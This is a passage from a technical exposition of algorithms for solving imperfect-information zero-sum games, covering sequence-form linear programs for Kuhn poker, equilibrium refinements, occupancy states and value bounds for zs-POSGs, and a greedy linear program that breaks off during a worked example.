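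Player 1 still cannot solve the program one stage at a time. Its choices before play reaches I determine how likely each position in I is, and its later choices determine what those positions are worth. Since v(I) depends on both, the solver must find all of x and v together.

### Kuhn poker solved

Leaving out the empty sequences, player 1's program for Kuhn poker has 12 variables for its sequences and 6 auxiliary variables. Suppose player 2 holds the king and player 1 has checked. The two bounds on the auxiliary variable v(K, after check) are

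−(1/6) [x(J, check) + x(Q, check)] if player 2 checks,
−(1/6) [x(J, check, fold) + x(Q, check, fold)] − (2/6) [x(J, check, call) + x(Q, check, call)] if player 2 bets

The cards inside x are player 1's. The other information sets have similar bounds.

In one optimal solution, player 1 always checks first. If player 2 then bets, player 1 always calls with the king, calls one time in three with the queen and never calls with the jack. Player 1's expected payoffs for each card player 2 may hold are:

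| Player 2's card | Player 2 checks | Player 2 bets | Worst case | v after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| King | −1 | −7/6 | −7/6 | −7/18 |

For example, if player 2 bets with the jack, player 1 wins 2 with the king. With the queen, player 1 loses 1 two-thirds of the time and wins 2 otherwise, for an average of 0. The two cards are equally likely, so the overall average is 1. If player 2 bets with the king, player 1 loses 1 with the jack and an average of 4/3 with the queen, so the overall average is −7/6.

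Each of player 2's cards has probability 1/3, so each auxiliary variable is one third of the corresponding worst case. The auxiliary variables after a bet are all 0, because player 1 never bets. The total is 1/3 + 0 − 7/18 = −1/18, so player 1 loses at most 1/18 of a chip per game on average.

The queen shows why player 1 must randomise. Let q be the probability that player 1 calls with the queen. If q is below 1/3, player 2 does best to bluff with the jack, and the worst-case value is (q − 1/2)/3. If q is above 1/3, player 2 stops bluffing, and the value is −q/6, because the extra calls only lose chips to the king. The two lines meet at q = 1/3, where the value is highest.

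This calculation only compares policies that differ in q. To prove that no policy of player 1 does better than −1/18, consider a policy for player 2. After a check, it always bets with the king, bets one time in three with the jack and never bets with the queen. After a bet, it always calls with the king, calls one time in three with the queen and never calls with the jack. Player 1 may move twice, so its best response involves a real backward recursion. As with v, the values below include the probabilities of chance and of the other player's actions:

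| Player 1's card | Best value after check, bet | Value of checking | Value of betting | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −2/9 | 1/9 − 2/9 = −1/9 | −1/6 | −1/9 |
| King | 1/9 | 5/18 + 1/9 = 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

In the column for checking, the first number comes from games where player 2 also checks, and the second is the value carried back from the later decision. The larger values add up to −1/18, so player 1 can get no more than that against this policy. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium.

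### Recovering the action probabilities

The solver returns a realization plan, and player 1 needs probabilities it can use at the table. Division supplies them:

d1(a | I) = x(σ(I)a) / x(σ(I))

With the queen, after a check and a bet, the probability of calling is (1/3)/1 = 1/3.

Division fails when the plan never leads to I. Kuhn poker has another optimal solution, in which player 1 always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three, and always checks the queen but calls with it two times in three. Here x(K, check) = 0, so x(K, check, fold) and x(K, check, call) are also 0, and the ratio is 0/0. The plan doesn't specify what to do with the king after a check and a bet. Any probabilities chosen there, even always folding the best card, give the same worst-case value, because player 1 never reaches this decision by following the plan. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect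 equilibrium of a two-player game*, call the result a behaviour plan, as distinct from a strategy, which covers every information set.

### Why the players must remember

The flow constraints use a single sequence σ(I) for each information set I. Perfect recall guarantees that this sequence is unique, because a player who remembers its own actions can distinguish positions that it reached by different actions.

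Consider again a player who moves left or right twice and has forgotten the first move by the second. Two sequences now lead to the same information set, and the player must use the same probabilities after both. In terms of sequences, this means

x(left, left) / x(left) = x(right, left) / x(right)

Clearing the fractions in this condition leaves products of variables on both sides. A program that omits the condition may return a plan that the player cannot follow, such as going left both times with probability one half and right both times otherwise.

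A small game shows how forgetting can reduce the payoff a player can guarantee. Player 2 secretly names left or right. Player 1 then moves twice, and receives 2 if player 2 named left and both moves are left, 1 if player 2 named right and both moves are right, and 0 otherwise. A player who remembers the first move can go left twice with probability 1/3 and right twice with probability 2/3, which guarantees 2/3. A forgetful player who randomises separately at each move goes left with probabilities p and q, and guarantees the smaller of 2pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). The best choice is p = q = √2 − 1, about 0.414, which guarantees only about 0.343. The exact value is irrational, so no linear program with rational coefficients can solve this game for the forgetful player, because the optimal value of such a program is never irrational.

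Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is harder still if both players have imperfect recall. For games with perfect recall, their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

Imperfect recall can describe a team as well as a player with a bad memory. Two bridge partners share their winnings but see different cards, so a model that treats them as one player must make that player forget one hand when playing the other. Bridge was the main motivation for *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), which connects these games to polynomial optimisation. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, games with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium,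 and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. A zs-POSG has perfect recall, so it avoids these problems.

### Optimal strategies that play badly

A solution to the program guarantees the value of the game but may contain obvious mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* with a game called Guess-the-Ace. With the players' names swapped to match the usage here, player 2 can either end the game at once, with no payment, or offer player 1 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should guess that it is not, which is right 51 times out of 52.

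The program has no reason to prefer that guess. Its auxiliary variable must satisfy

v ≤ 0 if player 2 ends the game,
v ≤ 1000 [(1/52) x(ace) + (51/52) x(other)] if player 2 makes the offer

The first bound keeps v at 0 whatever player 1 plans to guess, so every guess is optimal. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with Gambit, a game theory software package, they got a solution in which player 1 guesses the ace of spades with probability 1.

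Here the plan specifies an action, so there is no 0/0. The action is bad because it matters only if player 2 makes a mistake. The program does guard against deviations that would benefit the opponent. In Kuhn poker, player 2 must call a bet with the queen exactly one time in three, even though player 1 never bets in the equilibrium worked out above. Player 1 would gain by betting the jack if player 2 called less often, and by betting the king if player 2 called more often. But the program does not count what player 1 could gain by exploiting a deviation that costs player 2 money.

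The same problem can arise at histories that occur in ordinary play. Miltersen and Sørensen added a single raise to three-card poker, which is played with an ace, a king and a queen. In the solution they computed, player 1 checks with the ace, and player 2 sometimes bluffs with the queen. Player 1 then calls, although it could raise at no risk with the best card. Raising does not improve the worst case, because a sensible opponent would fold, but it earns more against an opponent who might call.

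Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed similar behaviour when they used the program in their software GALA. In their example, player 1 is sure to win $1, and then the opponent makes a mistake that would let player 1 win $10,000. A strategy that still plays for the $1 can be optimal.

### Adding mistakes to the program

Equilibrium refinements choose among optimal strategies by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, then letting the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. A sequential equilibrium requires each player to play optimally at every information set, given beliefs about the current position that fit the strategies. This requirement rules out guessing the ace of spades but not calling with the ace in three-card poker. Excluding dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, rules out that call. Quasi-perfect equilibria, which Eric van Damme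 introduced in 1984, satisfy both requirements.

To find one, Miltersen and Sørensen require every sequence of n actions to have a weight of at least εⁿ, where ε is a small positive number. Let k(ε) and l(ε) be the lists of these minimum weights for players 1 and 2. Applying duality to player 2's best response as before gives

maximise f·v + l(ε)·z
subject to Fᵀv + z ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ k(ε) and z ≥ 0

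The new variable z(τ) measures how much player 2 loses by ending τ with its last action instead of the best one available. The term l(ε)·z therefore rewards player 1 for exploiting the mistakes that player 2 has to make. In Guess-the-Ace, player 2 must now make the offer with probability at least ε. The objective becomes 1000ε [(1/52) x(ace) + (51/52) x(other)], so player 1 makes the correct guess with the highest probability it can, which approaches 1 as ε approaches zero.

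One must divide the weights to get action probabilities before letting ε go to zero. Suppose player 1 checks the king in Kuhn poker with only the minimum weight ε, then folds to a bet with only the minimum weight ε². Calling has the remaining weight ε − ε², so its probability is (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε, which approaches 1. If ε is set to zero first, all three weights vanish and the ratio is again 0/0.

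Reinhard Selten's older refinement, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, sets the minimum on each action instead of each sequence, so that x(σa) ≥ ε x(σ). The difference matters when a player could make a mistake later. Suppose player 1 can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky action followed by a second choice between 0 and a loss of $1,000. Under Selten's rule, taking the risky action more often makes the loss more likely, so player 1 avoids the risky action. Under the rule for sequences, the loss has a minimum weight of ε² however often player 1 takes the risky action, so both actions are acceptable.

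Under extensive-form perfection, a player therefore allows for its own future mistakes as well as the opponent's, while under quasi-perfection it allows only for the opponent's. A computer that carries out its moves reliably has little reason to plan around its own errors. Quasi-perfection also has a formal advantage, because a quasi-perfect equilibrium never uses a dominated strategy, whereas Jean-François Mertens found a two-player voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses one.

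Both refinements take polynomial time to compute in zero-sum games, but the obvious method is impractical. It solves the program once, with ε small enough to guarantee that the form of the solution stays the same as ε shrinks further. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, report that for quasi-perfect equilibria this guaranteed value is around 10⁻⁴² in Kuhn poker and 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³ in a somewhat larger poker game. Their method starts with a much larger ε and tests whether the solution keeps its form for all smaller values. If it does not, they halve ε and try again. In their experiments, ε never had to fall below one in a million, even for games with tens of thousands of nodes.

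How much a refinement gains depends on the mistakes opponents actually make. Farina and colleagues cite experiments by Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý on two small poker games with two models of opponent error, in which merely undominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. This need not hold in other games. In a version of Guess-the-Ace where player 2 can hand over another $1,000 after the guess, a quasi-perfect equilibrium still rules out guessing the ace of spades, but that guess is no longer dominated, because player 2 might make the gift only after it.

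## Occupancy measures, occupancy states and the shape of the continuation value

The sequence-form program finds a whole policy at once. To choose decision rules one stage at a time instead, player 1 must know what the rest of the game will be worth after each rule it could pick. This continuation value depends on how both players have played so far. The occupancy state is a probability distribution that summarises this past play. The occupancy measure is a simpler, related concept from single-player decision problems.

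### A linear program for a single decision-maker

In a Markov decision process, one player sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the player takes each action in each state. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, define it for games that may go on forever. With a single player, their definition reads

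μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at stage t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and the factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1. With b the starting distribution and p the transition probabilities, every occupancy measure satisfies one flow constraint for each state s′:

Σ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) b(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a)

The left side sums over a, and the right side over s and a. The weight at s′ comes either from starting there or from arriving from another state. Conversely, any non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total weight at s. The expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a weighted sum of these numbers, so a best policy solves the linear program

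maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over s and a
subject to the flow constraints and μ ≥ 0

Suppose an owner starts with a machine in good condition. Running it earns 1 and wears it out with probability 1/2. The owner can repair a worn machine at a cost of c, which makes it good again at the next stage, or leave it idle at no cost. With γ = 1/2, the flow constraints are

μ(run) = 1/2 + ½ [½ μ(run) + μ(repair)]
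μ(repair) + μ(idle) = ½ [½ μ(run) + μ(idle)]

An owner who always repairs has μ(run) = 4/5 and μ(repair) = 1/5, while one who never repairs has μ(run) = 2/3 and μ(idle) = 1/3. The objective is 4/5 − c/5 with repairs and 2/3 without, so repairing is better if it costs less than 2/3.

The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, but its policy is not the average of the two policies. Averaging the two owners' measures gives a policy that repairs a worn machine with probability 3/8, not 1/2, because the owner who never repairs has a worn machine more often and so has more weight in that state.

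The dual program has one variable v(s) for each state:

minimise (1 − γ) Σ b(s) v(s), summed over s
subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a, summed over s′

At the optimum, v(s) is the value of state s, at least for every state the best policy visits. The constraints describe backward induction, as they did for player 2 in the sequence form. The inequalities point the other way because here the player making the choices maximizes the value.

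### Realization plans as occupancy measures

If player 2's policy is fixed, player 1 also faces a Markov decision process, whose state is player 1's history h1. The flow constraints of this process contain the probability of each new observation, which depends on player 2's policy, so changing that policy changes the constraints.

Realization plans avoid this problem by leaving out everything player 1 does not control. For a hidden state s and histories h1 and h2, let C(s, h1, h2) be the contribution of chance, the probability that the game produces this state and these observations when the players take the actions recorded in h1 and h2. Let x(h1) and y(h2) be the weights that the two realization plans give to those actions. Then

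Pr(s, h1, h2) = C(s, h1, h2) · x(h1) · y(h2)

The product 1/6 · 0.08 · 0.4 from Kuhn poker has this form. Player 1's occupancy measure for h1 and a1 is therefore x(h1, a1), the weight of h1 followed by a1, times the sum of C(s, h1, h2) y(h2) over s and h2. That sum is the same for every action at h1. Dividing the occupancy measure by it gives x(h1, a1), which satisfies the flow constraints of the sequence form, and these do not involve player 2.

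This works because a history records a single path through the game. In the games that Kalogiannis and colleagues study, both players see the state, and play can reach the same state along many paths. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability p, player 2 chooses heads with probability q, and the next state records only whether they matched. The probability of a match is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is not a product of a term in p and a term in q. The set of occupancy measures available to player 1 then depends on player 2's policy. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore optimise over policies, since the policies available to each player do not depend on what the other does. Using histories keeps the players' constraints separate, but there are exponentially many histories.

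### The occupancy state

An occupancy measure describes the states and actions of a whole policy, whereas an occupancy state describes one stage, just before the players act. The occupancy state gives each combination of hidden state s and private histories h1 and h2 a probability o(s, h1, h2), which depends on the decision rules both players have used so far.

Suppose the players now use decision rules d1 and d2, and chance draws the next state s′ and the observations z1 and z2. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, write the next occupancy state o′ as

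o′(s′, (h1, a1, z1), (h2, a2, z2)) = d1(a1 | h1) d2(a2 | h2) Σ o(s, h1, h2) p(s′, z1, z2 | s, a1, a2), summed over s

The update involves no randomness. Play itself is random, but o and the two rules determine the next distribution exactly. The expected immediate reward also depends only on o and the two rules:

ρ(o, d1, d2) = Σ o(s, h1, h2) d1(a1 | h1) d2(a2 | h2) r(s, a1, a2), summed over everything

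Both formulas are linear in d1 when d2 is fixed, and linear in d2 when d1 is fixed, but they are not linear in the pair. Suppose each player picks heads or tails at the first stage. If player 2 always picks heads, averaging "always heads" and "always tails" for player 1 also averages the next occupancy states. If both players always pick heads, the next occupancy state puts all its weight on heads-heads, and if both always pick tails, it puts all its weight on tails-tails. The average of these two states has weight 1/2 on each of those outcomes, but if each player averages the two rules, the next occupancy state has weight 1/4 on each of the four combinations.

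We can leave the hidden state s out of the distribution without losing information. The probability of s given both histories depends only on the rules of the game, because x(h1) and y(h2) cancel when we compute it. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) uses a distribution over pairs of histories alone, as do Delage and colleagues.

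An occupancy state is still large. If each player has 1,024 possible histories, as in the earlier five-stage example, there are more than a million pairs of histories. It also condenses the players' past very little. Because histories include actions, one can work out from o how each player behaved at every history that player could have reached, and only the rules at histories that never occur are lost.

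Researchers first used occupancy states for teams, whose members can agree on their decision rules in advance. Garrido-Merchán notes a theorem that turns the team's problem into a Markov decision process over occupancy states, provided the planner knows the transition and observation probabilities. Opponents do not share their rules, so neither player in a zs-POSG knows the occupancy state during play, but a computer works with it while planning.

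Wiggers and colleagues, in one part of their paper, treated past decision rules as if both players could see them. Buffet and colleagues and Delage and colleagues showed that the value is well defined without this assumption. They considered all mixed strategies for the whole game that are consistent with reaching o. These strategies form a convex set, and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so the minimax theorem applies from o onwards. Delage and colleagues then proved that the values at successive stages satisfy

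V(o) = max over d1 of min over d2 of [ρ(o, d1, d2) + V′(o′)]

where V′ is the continuation value, the value of the game from the next stage on. After the last stage it is zero. Backward induction is therefore valid on occupancy states, although it fails on player 1's own history. The remaining difficulty is that there are infinitely many occupancy states, so no table can list their values. A solver has to compute values at a few of them and infer the rest, and what it can infer depends on the shape of V.

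### Player 2's history and what it implies

The first step is to separate the probability that player 2 holds h2 from what h2 implies about everything player 2 cannot see:

o(s, h1, h2) = Pr(h2) · c(s, h1 | h2)

The second factor is the conditional occupancy state. Substituting the product formula for o gives

c(s, h1 | h2) = C(s, h1, h2) x(h1) / Σ C(s, h1, h2) x(h1), with the sum over s and h1

Player 2's weight y(h2) has cancelled. Player 2's past decision rules affect how likely it is to hold h2, but not what h2 implies about s and h1.

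Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the king and player 1 has checked. In the solution where player 1 always checks first, player 1 is equally likely to hold the jack or the queen. In the solution where player 1 bets the jack one time in three, a check makes the jack less likely, so its probability is 2/5 and the queen's is 3/5. Neither pair of probabilities depends on how often player 2 bets its king.

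The names for these objects vary. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, call the distribution given one player's history a private occupancy state. Escudie and colleagues (2025) call it a marginal occupancy state, although it is a conditional distribution. Wiggers and colleagues use "marginal" in its usual sense, for the list of probabilities Pr(h2).

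### Value vectors and vector sets

Fix a policy for player 1 from some stage onwards. Suppose that player 2, holding h2, also fixes a plan for the rest of the game, which gives an action now and an action after each sequence of observations it may receive later. Player 1's expected payoff from here on then depends only on s and h1. These payoffs form a value vector α(s, h1), and at h2 player 1 can expect

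α(c) = Σ c(s, h1 | h2) α(s, h1), summed over s and h1

The same plans are available to player 2 at every h2. With player 1's later policy held fixed, the value vectors for all these plans form a set Γ, which is finite but can be very large. With two actions and two observations, player 2 has 2 plans when one stage remains, 8 when two remain, 128 when three remain and more than two billion when five remain.

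The value of the rest of the game is the highest worst-case payoff of any later policy. The minimum over player 2's policies separates into one minimum for each history, just as it did in the one-stage game, so

V(o) = max over Γ of Σ Pr(h2) min over α in Γ of α(c), summed over h2, with c the conditional occupancy state given h2

Player 1 picks a later policy, which determines a vector set. This choice is outside the sum because player 1 cannot see h2. The sum averages over the histories player 2 may hold, and the minimum is inside it because player 2 knows h2 when it replies. There are infinitely many vector sets, one for each later policy of player 1, because these policies can randomise.

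The L/R game shows how the formula works when it is the last stage of a longer game. Player 1 plays T or B, and player 2 sees L or R and replies l or r. Two of player 1's rules give these vector sets:

| Probability of T | Reply | Payoff under L | Payoff under R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | l | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | r | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | l | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| 1/4 | r | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Let q be the probability of L. The smallest payoffs in the first set are 1/2 under L and 1 under R, which average 1 − q/2. The smallest payoffs in the second set average 1/2 + q/4. These are the two lines found earlier, and the value is the larger of the two at each q.

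Moving the minimum outside the sum would change the game back to the one in which the opponent cannot see L or R. Moving the maximum inside the sum would let player 1 choose a different rule for each of player 2's histories. At q = 1/2, player 1 could then secure 3/4 under L and 1 under R, for an average of 7/8 instead of 3/4.

In hidden-choice matching pennies, player 2 has nothing left to decide at stage 1, so each vector set contains a single vector. If player 1 guesses heads with probability g, its expected payoff is 2g − 1 when the coin shows heads and 1 − 2g when it shows tails. Let q be the probability that player 2 hid heads. Then

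V(o) = max over g of [q(2g − 1) + (1 − q)(1 − 2g)] = max over g of (2q − 1)(2g − 1) = |2q − 1|

Player 1 should guess the more likely side. The value is 1 if player 2 always hides the same side and 0 if they hide each side half the time, so player 2 chooses q = 1/2 at stage 0. If the maximum were inside the sum, player 1 would in effect see the coin, and the value would be 1 for every q.

When both players also see public observations, player 1 can choose a different later policy for each public history. Escudie and colleagues' 2025 theorem therefore applies the formula above to each public history separately and adds the results, which puts another sum in front of the maximum.

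The formula contains conditional probabilities, but it requires no division. Multiplying c by Pr(h2) gives back o, so each term equals

Pr(h2) α(c) = Σ o(s, h1, h2) α(s, h1), summed over s and h1

For a fixed value vector, this is linear in the occupancy state.

### Neither convex nor concave

In problems with a single player who cannot see the state, the value is a maximum of linear functions of the player's belief, as Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973, and is therefore convex. The same holds for a team, with the occupancy state in place of the belief. With an opponent, the value becomes a maximum of minima, which need not be convex or concave.

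Suppose that in the L/R game neither player can see whether L or R holds. There is then only one h2, and the conditional occupancy state is just the probability q of L. The value of the game at four points is:

| Probability of L | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 13/12 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The function is not convex, because its value at q = 1/3 is 13/12, which lies above the 5/6 on the straight line between its values at q = 0 and q = 2/3. It is not concave either, because its value at q = 2/3 is 2/3, which lies below the 11/12 on the line between its values at q = 1/3 and q = 1.

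Cunha and colleagues recover convexity by describing an occupancy state as a distribution over conditional occupancy states. Mixing two occupancy states under this description keeps their conditionals separate, which amounts to telling player 2 which of the two holds. Suppose chance selects q = 0 or q = 2/3 with equal probability. If player 2 learns which one, the game is worth 5/6, the average of the two values. If player 2 does not learn it, both players face an overall probability of 1/3 for L, and the game is worth 13/12. In general, when player 2 learns which part of the mixture holds, the value is convex under the new description, because player 1 must use a single policy for both parts and so can get at most the average of their values.

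### Using a stored value at a new occupancy state

Suppose a solver has found a good later policy for player 1 at one occupancy state and stored its worst-case value there. What does the same policy guarantee at other occupancy states? Since 2016, researchers have found progressively stronger answers.

For each h2, Wiggers and colleagues store player 1's payoff under its policy when player 2 makes its best reply at that history. The average of these payoffs, weighted by Pr(h2), is the policy's worst-case value. If the weights change but the conditionals do not, player 2's best replies stay the same, so the stored payoffs do too. The policy's worst-case value is therefore linear in the weights, and V, the maximum over all policies, is convex in them. In the L/R game, the stored payoffs for playing T half the time are 1/2 and 1. Their weighted average at q = 0.8 is 0.6, so player 1 can secure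 at least that much. The true value there is 0.7.

Symmetrically, V is concave in the probabilities of h1 when the conditionals given h1 are fixed, so stored policies of player 2 give upper bounds. Ponssard and Sorin had proved similar results for games in which a single chance move determines all the hidden information. Wiggers and colleagues extended them to games whose state keeps changing.

Wiggers and colleagues start their proof at the last stage, which is a one-stage game with a fixed table of rewards and a varying distribution over histories. At earlier stages there is no such fixed table, because an action's value also depends on the decision rules, which determine the next occupancy state. They therefore work backwards, proving at each stage that the value of a best reply to a fixed policy is linear in the weights.

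The stored numbers remain valid however player 2 has played so far, because player 2's past rules cancel out of the conditionals. They may become invalid if player 1 has played differently, because this changes the conditionals. The theorem cannot relate two occupancy states whose conditionals differ, even if the states are almost identical.

Buffet and colleagues took a different approach and did not rely on convexity or concavity. They proved that V is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can change by at most a constant λ times the distance between two occupancy states. Delage and colleagues found that, without discounting, one can take

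λ = ½ × (number of stages left) × (largest reward − smallest reward)

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The factor ½ is there because moving an amount of probability from one place to another counts twice in this sum. Delage and colleagues then combined this with the earlier result. For player 1, the combined bound is

V(o) ≥ Σ Pr(h2) ν(h2) − λ ‖o − õ‖, summed over h2

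Here the ν(h2) are the stored numbers, and õ is the occupancy state with the new weights and the stored conditionals. Only changing the conditionals loosens the bound, by λ times the distance. The bound holds at every occupancy state, but it is weak when the conditionals differ a lot or many stages remain.

Cunha and colleagues proved the formula with vector sets, which store more about each policy. A vector set contains player 1's payoff for each s and h1 separately, so a solver can average these payoffs with the new conditionals and take the minimum again. The result is the stored policy's exact worst-case value at the new occupancy state, which is a lower bound on V. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024) point out in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* that every vector set gives such a bound, so a growing collection of sets approaches the true value from below.

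A noisy version of the L/R game shows the difference. L and R are equally likely, and player 2 sees a signal that is wrong with probability e. Suppose the solver has stored the rule "play T half the time" from the case e = 0. Rewards range from 0 to 3, so λ = 3/2, and the distance between the two occupancy states is 2e.

| Error rate e | True value | Bound from the vector set | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
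| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.05 | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0 |

At e = 0.25, the Lipschitz bound is no better than the smallest reward in the game. The result of Wiggers and colleagues gives a bound only in the first row, because any error changes the conditionals.

Player 2's policies give upper bounds in the same way, with maximum and minimum swapped. Player 2's optimal strategy for e = 0 always replies r to L and replies r to R with probability 3/4. If player 2 keeps this strategy when e = 0.25, player 1 can get at most 29/32, or about 0.906. The noisy game's value is therefore between 0.750 and 0.906, and we can find these bounds without solving that game.

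These lower bounds require a vector set that is complete, or at least contains player 2's best reply at the new occupancy state. When e = 0.25, player 1's best rule is to play T with probability 5/8, and always replying r is then a best response. A solver that stored only the vector for r would have the correct value at that point, 13/16. But if it reused this vector at e = 0, it would again get 13/16, above the true value of 3/4. The rule guarantees only 9/16 there, because player 2 does better by replying l to R.

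## The greedy linear program, step by step

In the one-stage game, player 1 maximised a sum of minima, with one auxiliary variable for each opponent history. At an earlier stage of a longer game, player 1 must add the continuation value to the immediate payoff. That value is itself a maximum of minima, and it depends on the decision rules both players use now. In 2025, Escudie and colleagues combined these calculations in a single linear program whose solution gives a greedy decision rule. The program takes as inputs an occupancy state o and a finite collection of stored vector sets, one for each later policy of player 1 that the solver has kept.

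### Inserting the continuation value

The problem at o is

max over d1 of min over d2 of [ρ(o, d1, d2) + V′(o′)]

After this stage, player 2's history is h2 followed by its action a2 and its new observation z2, which includes any public observation. For each vector set Γ, the worst case of the later policy is a sum over these longer histories, where each history contributes its own minimum over the value vectors α in Γ. The expressions inside each minimum are linear in o′, and each entry of o′ is the product of d1(a1 | h1), d2(a2 | h2) and a number determined by o and the rules of the game.

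It helps to collect those numbers, together with the immediate reward, in one coefficient:

Gα(h1, h2, a1, a2, z2) = Σ o(s, h1, h2) p(s′, z1, z2 | s, a1, a2) [r(s, a1, a2) + α(s′, (h1, a1, z1))], summed over s, s′ and z1

The solver can compute every Gα before it looks for d1. Now suppose that player 2 takes a2 at h2 and player 1 later follows the policy behind Γ. The contribution to player 1's payoff is

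R(Γ, h2, a2) = Σ min over α in Γ of [Σ d1(a1 | h1) Gα(h1, h2, a1, a2, z2)]

where the outer sum runs over z2 and the inner one over h1 and a1. This number already includes the probability of h2. The problem becomes

max over d1 of min over d2 of max over Γ of Σ d2(a2 | h2) R(Γ, h2, a2), summed over h2 and a2

The probability d2(a2 | h2) can stand outside the minimum over α because it is never negative and is the same for every α.

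Inside the bracket, Gα multiplies the reward by the probability of the observations, so adding over z2 counts the reward once. The formula printed in the appendix of the 2025 paper adds the reward without that probability, so it counts the reward once for each observation player 2 might receive. The formula in Escudie and colleagues' 2024 version multiplies the reward by the probability but also divides it by the number of player 2's observations, which makes it too small. With a reward of 1 and two equally likely observations, the correct total is 1, but the 2025 formula gives 2 and the 2024 formula gives 1/2. The three formulas agree when player 2 has only one possible observation.

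### Changing the order

In the problem as it now stands, player 1 maximizes, then player 2 minimizes, then player 1 maximizes again. Auxiliary variables can replace the minimum only if player 2 replies last, so the second maximum has to move in front of the minimum.

Simply swapping them would change the answer. In hidden-choice matching pennies, suppose the solver has stored the later policies "guess heads" and "guess tails". If player 1 picks between them after learning how likely each side is, player 2's best strategy is to hide each side half the time, and the value is 0. If player 1 must pick one policy first, player 2 hides the opposite side, and the value is −1.

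The solution is to let player 1 draw a vector set at random, with probabilities ξ(Γ). When player 1 chooses after player 2, this gains it nothing, since an average never exceeds its largest term. But for a fixed d1 the payoff is now linear in ξ and linear in d2, and both range over convex sets, so the minimax theorem allows the exchange. As in the one-stage game, the minimum over d2 then splits into a separate minimum at each history, so the problem is

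max over d1 and ξ of Σ min over a2 of [Σ ξ(Γ) R(Γ, h2, a2)]

with the outer sum over h2 and the inner sum over Γ.

### One joint variable

A final obstacle is that R contains d1, so the formula multiplies ξ(Γ) by d1(a1 | h1), and both are unknown. The sequence form dealt with a similar product by treating it as a variable in its own right. Here the new variable is

θ(a1, Γ | h1) = ξ(Γ) d1(a1 | h1)

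which is the probability that player 1, holding h1, takes a1 now and follows the policy behind Γ afterwards. Since ξ(Γ) is not negative, it can move inside the minimum over α, where it combines with d1.

Two layers of auxiliary variables then replace the two kinds of minimum. The variable β(Γ, h2, a2, z2) replaces the minimum over α, which is player 2's choice at a later stage. The variable v(h2) replaces the minimum over a2, its choice now. The full program, which is Theorem D.3 in the 2025 paper apart from the correction to the reward, is

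maximise Σ v(h2), summed over h2
subject to v(h2) ≤ Σ β(Γ, h2, a2, z2) for every h2 and a2, summed over Γ and z2,
β(Γ, h2, a2, z2) ≤ Σ θ(a1, Γ | h1) Gα(h1, h2, a1, a2, z2) for every Γ, every α in Γ, and every h2, a2 and z2, summed over h1 and a1,
Σ θ(a1, Γ | h1) = 1 for every h1, summed over a1 and Γ, and θ ≥ 0

Maximisation pushes both layers up to their bounds, for the reason given for the one-stage program. The objective has no weights Pr(h2) because the coefficients Gα already contain them. Player 1's decision rule is then

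d1(a1 | h1) = Σ θ(a1, Γ | h1), summed over Γ

This program is slightly less restrictive than the derivation. A product ξ(Γ) d1(a1 | h1) would give each Γ the same total probability at every h1 and make the draw of Γ independent of the action, but the program requires neither. Player 1 may therefore pair different actions with different later policies.

This extra freedom is legitimate because player 1 can carry out such a plan. At h1 it draws a pair, plays the action, and then follows the later policy it remembers drawing. By Kuhn's theorem, an ordinary policy has the same effect without the remembered draw. Therefore, if each stored vector set includes all of player 2's possible later plans, player 1 can guarantee at least the program's value from o onwards.

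### A worked example

Suppose player 1 picks L or R while player 2 tries to guess the pick. Player 1 receives 1 if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. Player 2 then learns the pick, and they play the L/R game from the earlier sections, in which player 1 plays T or B and player 2 replies l or r. The solver has stored two later policies for player 1, "play T with probability 1/2" and "play T with probability 1/4". Their worst-case payoffs in the L/R game are:

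| Later policy | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| T with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| T with probability 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

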